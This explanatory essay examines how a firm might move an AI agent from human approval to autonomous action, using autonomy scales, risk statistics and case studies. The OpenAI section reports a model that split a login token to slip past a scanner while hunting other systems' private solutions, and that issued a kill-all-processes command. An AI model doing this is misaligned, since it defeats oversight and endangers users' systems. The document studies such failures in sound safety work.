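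*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) provides the scale that best fits the firm's decision. At level A0 the agent only observes, and at A1 it can make proposals. At A2 it carries out consequential actions only after a person or an equivalent external check confirms them. At A3 it acts alone within fixed limits, and at A4 it can also delegate limited authority to other agents. Dropping the approval step would move the firm's agent from A2 to A3.

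Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Later summaries differ on the fourth level. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the agent needs the user only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, it needs the user's permission in specified risky situations. An agent that finds a way around every obstacle would never ask for help under the first description. Under the second, the firm decides in advance which situations require a person, and the gate can enforce that decision.

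Feng and colleagues also distinguish an agent's autonomy from its capability and its tools. An agent that can only operate a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision, while a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. They treat autonomy as a design decision, so a firm can install a better model without giving it wider permissions.

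They say the developer chooses the level, and they propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates so that other developers and agents know how an agent behaves. For the firm, a certificate would be most useful if it named the exact version of the agent and the tools it had during the assessment. *ARC* is for organizations that build their own agents, and it requires stricter governance as autonomy rises.

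### Widening one thing at a time

If a firm stops requiring approval for an agent's actions, allows deletions and adds four copies of the agent in the same week, it won't know which change caused a rise in errors. It can avoid this by making one change at a time.

| What widens | Present arrangement | Possible first step | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A person approves every change | Address corrections run without approval | A correction triggers a faulty script |
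| Unattended time | A person sees each change | A person checks the results every evening | A fault repeats all day |
| Reversibility | Deletions need approval | The agent may archive records but not delete them | Staff can't find an archived record |
| Number of copies | One agent | Two agents on separate tables | Both make the same mistake |

Each increase in autonomy also needs testing together with the earlier ones. Letting an agent archive customer records may be safe if a person checks its work every evening, and checking only once a week may be safe if the agent just corrects addresses. With both changes, the agent could archive active customers' records for a week before anyone noticed.

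It makes sense to widen autonomy first for reversible changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code can edit files inside a project without a separate safety check because users can review the edits in the project's version history. Similarly, the firm could let its agent correct an address without a separate check if the firm keeps the old address.

Before the firm removes any approval requirement, it can run the gate in the background. The predictor scores each change, the reviewer still decides, and the firm examines changes that the reviewer refused but the gate would have allowed. The firm can also add fake dangerous changes to the reviewer's queue, as in the study with the testers, provided that approving one has no effect.

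This phase also gives a rough estimate of how many faulty changes both the reviewer and the gate miss. Suppose the reviewer catches 40 and the gate catches 36, including 30 of the reviewer's 40, or 75 percent. If the gate catches the same share of all faulty changes, there were 48 in total. The reviewer and the gate caught 46 between them, so both missed two.

The estimate is too low if the reviewer and the gate tend to miss the same things. In the study with 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers caught 143 and auto mode caught 937, including 137 that the testers also caught. The same calculation would give an estimate of about 35 commands that got past both, but the actual number was 110.

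Next, the firm estimates the risk of the first step. At the earlier estimates of one in 100 million per address correction and one in 20,000 per merge, a year of corrections has a total risk of about 0.01 percent, and a year of merges about 0.5 percent. Dropping approval only for the corrections would remove 99 percent of the reviewer's work and use about one-hundredth of the risk budget. The reviewer would then have more time for the merges.

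### A capped trial with a way back

A trial should resolve the uncertainty that matters most to the decision. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested choosing scientific experiments by how much they are likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct, and using a gate to reject dangerous ones. The firm can choose its trial the same way. If every theory predicts that address corrections will go well, the firm will learn nothing from a thousand of them about the script that deletes order histories.

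Running a few merges on a full copy of the acquired shop's systems would reveal much more. The theory about the deleting script had a posterior of 2 percent, and under that theory each merge has a 60 percent chance of causing harm. If three merges on the copy cause no harm, the posterior falls to about 0.13 percent, assuming that whether the script acts is independent from one merge to the next.

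When the trial moves to the live database, the firm needs a limit on the damage as well as on the estimated risk. For example, the agent could make 1,000 address corrections over five weeks, at most 50 a day, while the firm keeps every old address. Even if every probability in the firm's calculation is wrong, it will have to restore at most 1,000 addresses, as long as the corrections have no side effects.

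The firm should also decide before the trial what will end it early. A harm event should end it immediately, but harm events are so rare that the firm also needs a more sensitive signal, such as the number of recoverable errors. Suppose the firm normally sees two such errors per 1,000 corrections and will end a 1,000-correction trial if it reaches six. If the error rate hasn't changed and the errors are independent, the chance of ending the trial by mistake is about 1.7 percent. If the error rate has tripled, the chance of reaching six errors is still only 55 percent. A lower limit would catch more real problems but also cause more false alarms.

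Other conditions need no statistics. The permission could lapse when the agent, the predictor or the merging software is updated, and after six months in any case, unless the firm renews it. To renew it, a manager would have to look at the evidence again. Without an end date, the permission would continue even if everyone forgot about it.

Ending the permission works only if the old arrangement is still available. If the reviewer has moved to another job and nobody else knows the database, the firm can't simply go back to approving 40 changes a day. It could keep a trained reviewer for the first year and have that person check a random sample of the agent's changes. These checks would also catch errors that nobody reported.

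### What a clean record proves

After n harmless changes, the 95 percent upper limit on the probability that a change causes harm is about 3/n. If each change independently has the same probability p of causing harm, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

After a year of 10,000 changes without a harm event, the upper limit on the harm rate is about one in 3,300 changes. If that were the true rate, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one harm event in the next 10,000 changes.

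Self-driving cars pose the same problem. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was as safe as human drivers in the United States. The death rate for human drivers was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A similar test for crashes reported to the police would take only about 1.6 million miles, because those crashes are far more common than deaths. Recoverable errors are likewise more common than lost records, so the firm can learn from them more quickly.

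Running more copies of the agent would produce evidence faster. If 300 firms each ran the same agent, they could make the three million changes needed for a limit of one in a million in one year instead of 300. But they would also expose all their customers to the risk before anyone knew how large it was. The changes also might not be independent. A bug that appears only when a new tax year begins could stay hidden through millions of changes and then affect every firm on the same day.

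A clean test record is weaker evidence when the attempts are not independent. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, prepared 72 prompt injection scenarios to test auto mode and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.4 percent for each model. If repeated runs of the same scenario usually end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 attempts, and the limit is about 4 percent. The attacks were also designed against an older Claude model, so attacks designed against auto mode itself might succeed more often.

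A clean record also applies only to the conditions in which the agent earned it. If the firm updates the agent every three months, each version makes only about 2,500 changes, and the limit for that version is about one in 830. Some evidence from earlier versions probably carries over, but the 3/n formula doesn't measure how much.

The firm can draw stronger conclusions if it has other reasons to trust the agent. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2021), study gradual deployment, where each period of operation without accidents is a reason to allow a longer one. They combine the operating record with confidence gained before deployment, and make conservative assumptions about anything that confidence doesn't settle.

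A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose tests on copies give the firm 90 percent confidence that the agent causes practically no harm without approval. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, its harm rate could be anything. Let x be the chance that an unsafe agent would have produced the clean record so far, and let the next stage be k times as long as that record. The chance of harm in the next stage is then

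0.1 × (x − x^(1+k)) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

The firm doesn't know x, so it uses the value that makes the result highest. This worst-case value is between the extremes, because a very dangerous agent would probably have caused harm already and a nearly harmless one is unlikely to cause harm soon.

| Length of the next stage | Highest chance of harm |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of the record | 0.4% |
| Same as the record | 2.6% |
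| Ten times the record | 7.3% |

To keep the risk of the next stage below 1 percent, the firm has to make that stage slightly less than 0.3 times as long as the record. After 1,000 clean changes made without approval, the firm could allow almost 300 more before reassessing.

This approach can't justify the first stage, because without a record the chance of harm could be the full 10 percent. The firm has to reduce that uncertainty beforehand or make the first stage small enough that it could tolerate the damage. Splitting the work into stages also doesn't make an unsafe agent safe. An agent with a dangerous fault will probably cause harm eventually, and the caps limit how much damage it can do before the firm stops it.

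### Learning from harm takes another training run

Suppose a merge in March triggers the old script and destroys 40 order histories. The firm would like the predictor to learn from this at once. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues allows the outcome into training only as an ordinary record in a larger dataset for a later run. If that run is in September, the predictor will continue to miss this risk for six months, during which the agent proposes about 50 merges.

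The delay is a drawback of consequence invariance, but without that rule, a predictor might benefit from estimates that led staff to overlook harm or leave it out of the log.

The firm can respond to the March merge without retraining the predictor. The surrounding code could add a record of the merge and its outcome to later queries. A good predictor would treat the record like any other new fact in a question and raise its estimate of harm for similar merges. This would work only if the predictor recognized which later merges were similar and the record fit within the length limit on queries.

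The firm can also change the code around the predictor by lowering C for merges, blocking every merge that involves the acquired shop, or bringing back human approval. These measures will stop harmless merges too, but they take effect the same day and don't involve selecting a predictor by its results.

The firm also needs to be careful about when it next retrains the predictor. If it retrains whenever staff complain about blocked changes and stops when the complaints stop, it is again selecting for low harm estimates, this time over several runs. A fixed schedule, such as one run every six months, avoids this. The firm can then choose between new versions by comparing their accuracy on a fixed dataset that includes the March merge.

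### How OpenAI restored access to its long-running model

OpenAI followed several of these steps in 2026, though it used ordinary language models and published no harm probabilities. It first gave staff limited, monitored access to its long-running model, then paused that access after incidents like the public submission.

One of these incidents shows why OpenAI stopped relying on checks of single actions. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the grading server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the complete token never appeared in one place. It wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

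OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them better. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a few of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It reports, without giving numbers, that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. The replays couldn't recreate each incident exactly, because the model acts partly at random and OpenAI couldn't rebuild every environment perfectly.

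The judgment of low severity is open to question. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it could run, so it did little damage, but it might have done much more if the machine had responded faster. OpenAI doesn't say whether it graded the incidents by their actual or their possible damage. Possible damage is more relevant to a decision about wider access, because the next attempt may succeed.

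OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards by 20 July, several weeks after it restored limited access. It was also adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often. A few weeks without serious incidents puts only a loose upper bound on the risk, especially if each adjustment changes the system being tested.

### How Anthropic replaced approvals in Claude Code

Anthropic's auto mode is closer to the firm's decision, because it replaces a person's approval of individual actions. A language model called the classifier checks each risky action and either allows or blocks it. In the first version Anthropic described, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in two stages. A quick first stage blocked anything suspicious, and the second reasoned about what the first had blocked.

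The second stage made the tool much less annoying but less safe. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, it reduced wrongful blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, it raised the share that the tool missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true share missed with the second stage could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

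Anthropic has published results for several other sets of dangerous actions, some of them for later versions.

| Dangerous actions | Share the classifier missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions beyond the agent's instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 commands from the study with testers | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real programming sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those that the old version had caught. Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The firm could also give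 its predictor more context without retraining it.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The sessions came only from users who had agreed to share their data, and an AI model graded the harm.

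If the firm's gate had the error rates from the first tests, it would wrongly block about 40 of the year's 10,000 changes. It would miss an average of 1.7 out of ten harmful proposals, giving about an 80 percent chance of at least one harm event. Error rates from programming may not apply to a customer database, but the miss rate would have to be more than a hundred times lower to meet the firm's 1 percent budget.

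The classifier also differs from the predictor in that it mainly judges whether an action breaks a rule and whether the user authorized it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the user as having agreed to it. Consent makes no difference to the firm's H. If an employee asks for a deletion that permanently destroys a customer's record, the customer has still lost it. The classifier also returns a verdict rather than a probability, like the gates in the OSGuard tests, so the firm couldn't add up its outputs over a year.

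The two designs also treat the agent's explanations differently. Anthropic removes them before the classifier sees the session, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also removes the results of the agent's commands. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond the agent's instructions. Bengio and colleagues would keep such text and record who wrote it. That preserves useful evidence, but Anthropic's test suggests that current language models don't reliably use it well.

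The classifier is the kind of language model that Bengio and colleagues want to avoid using as a gate. It also comes from the same company as the agent, so the two may share blind spots. Anthropic does limit repeated attempts by having Claude Code go back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Auto mode gave Claude more autonomy in more than one way at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, so users gave up many approvals and left it unattended for longer. In late October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most other Claude apps, but the published results cover only Claude Code.

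In both cases, the company that built the agent decided when the evidence was good enough. Anthropic does let users and administrators switch auto mode off, and it advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. For the firm, these include a bulk merge in the live customer database.
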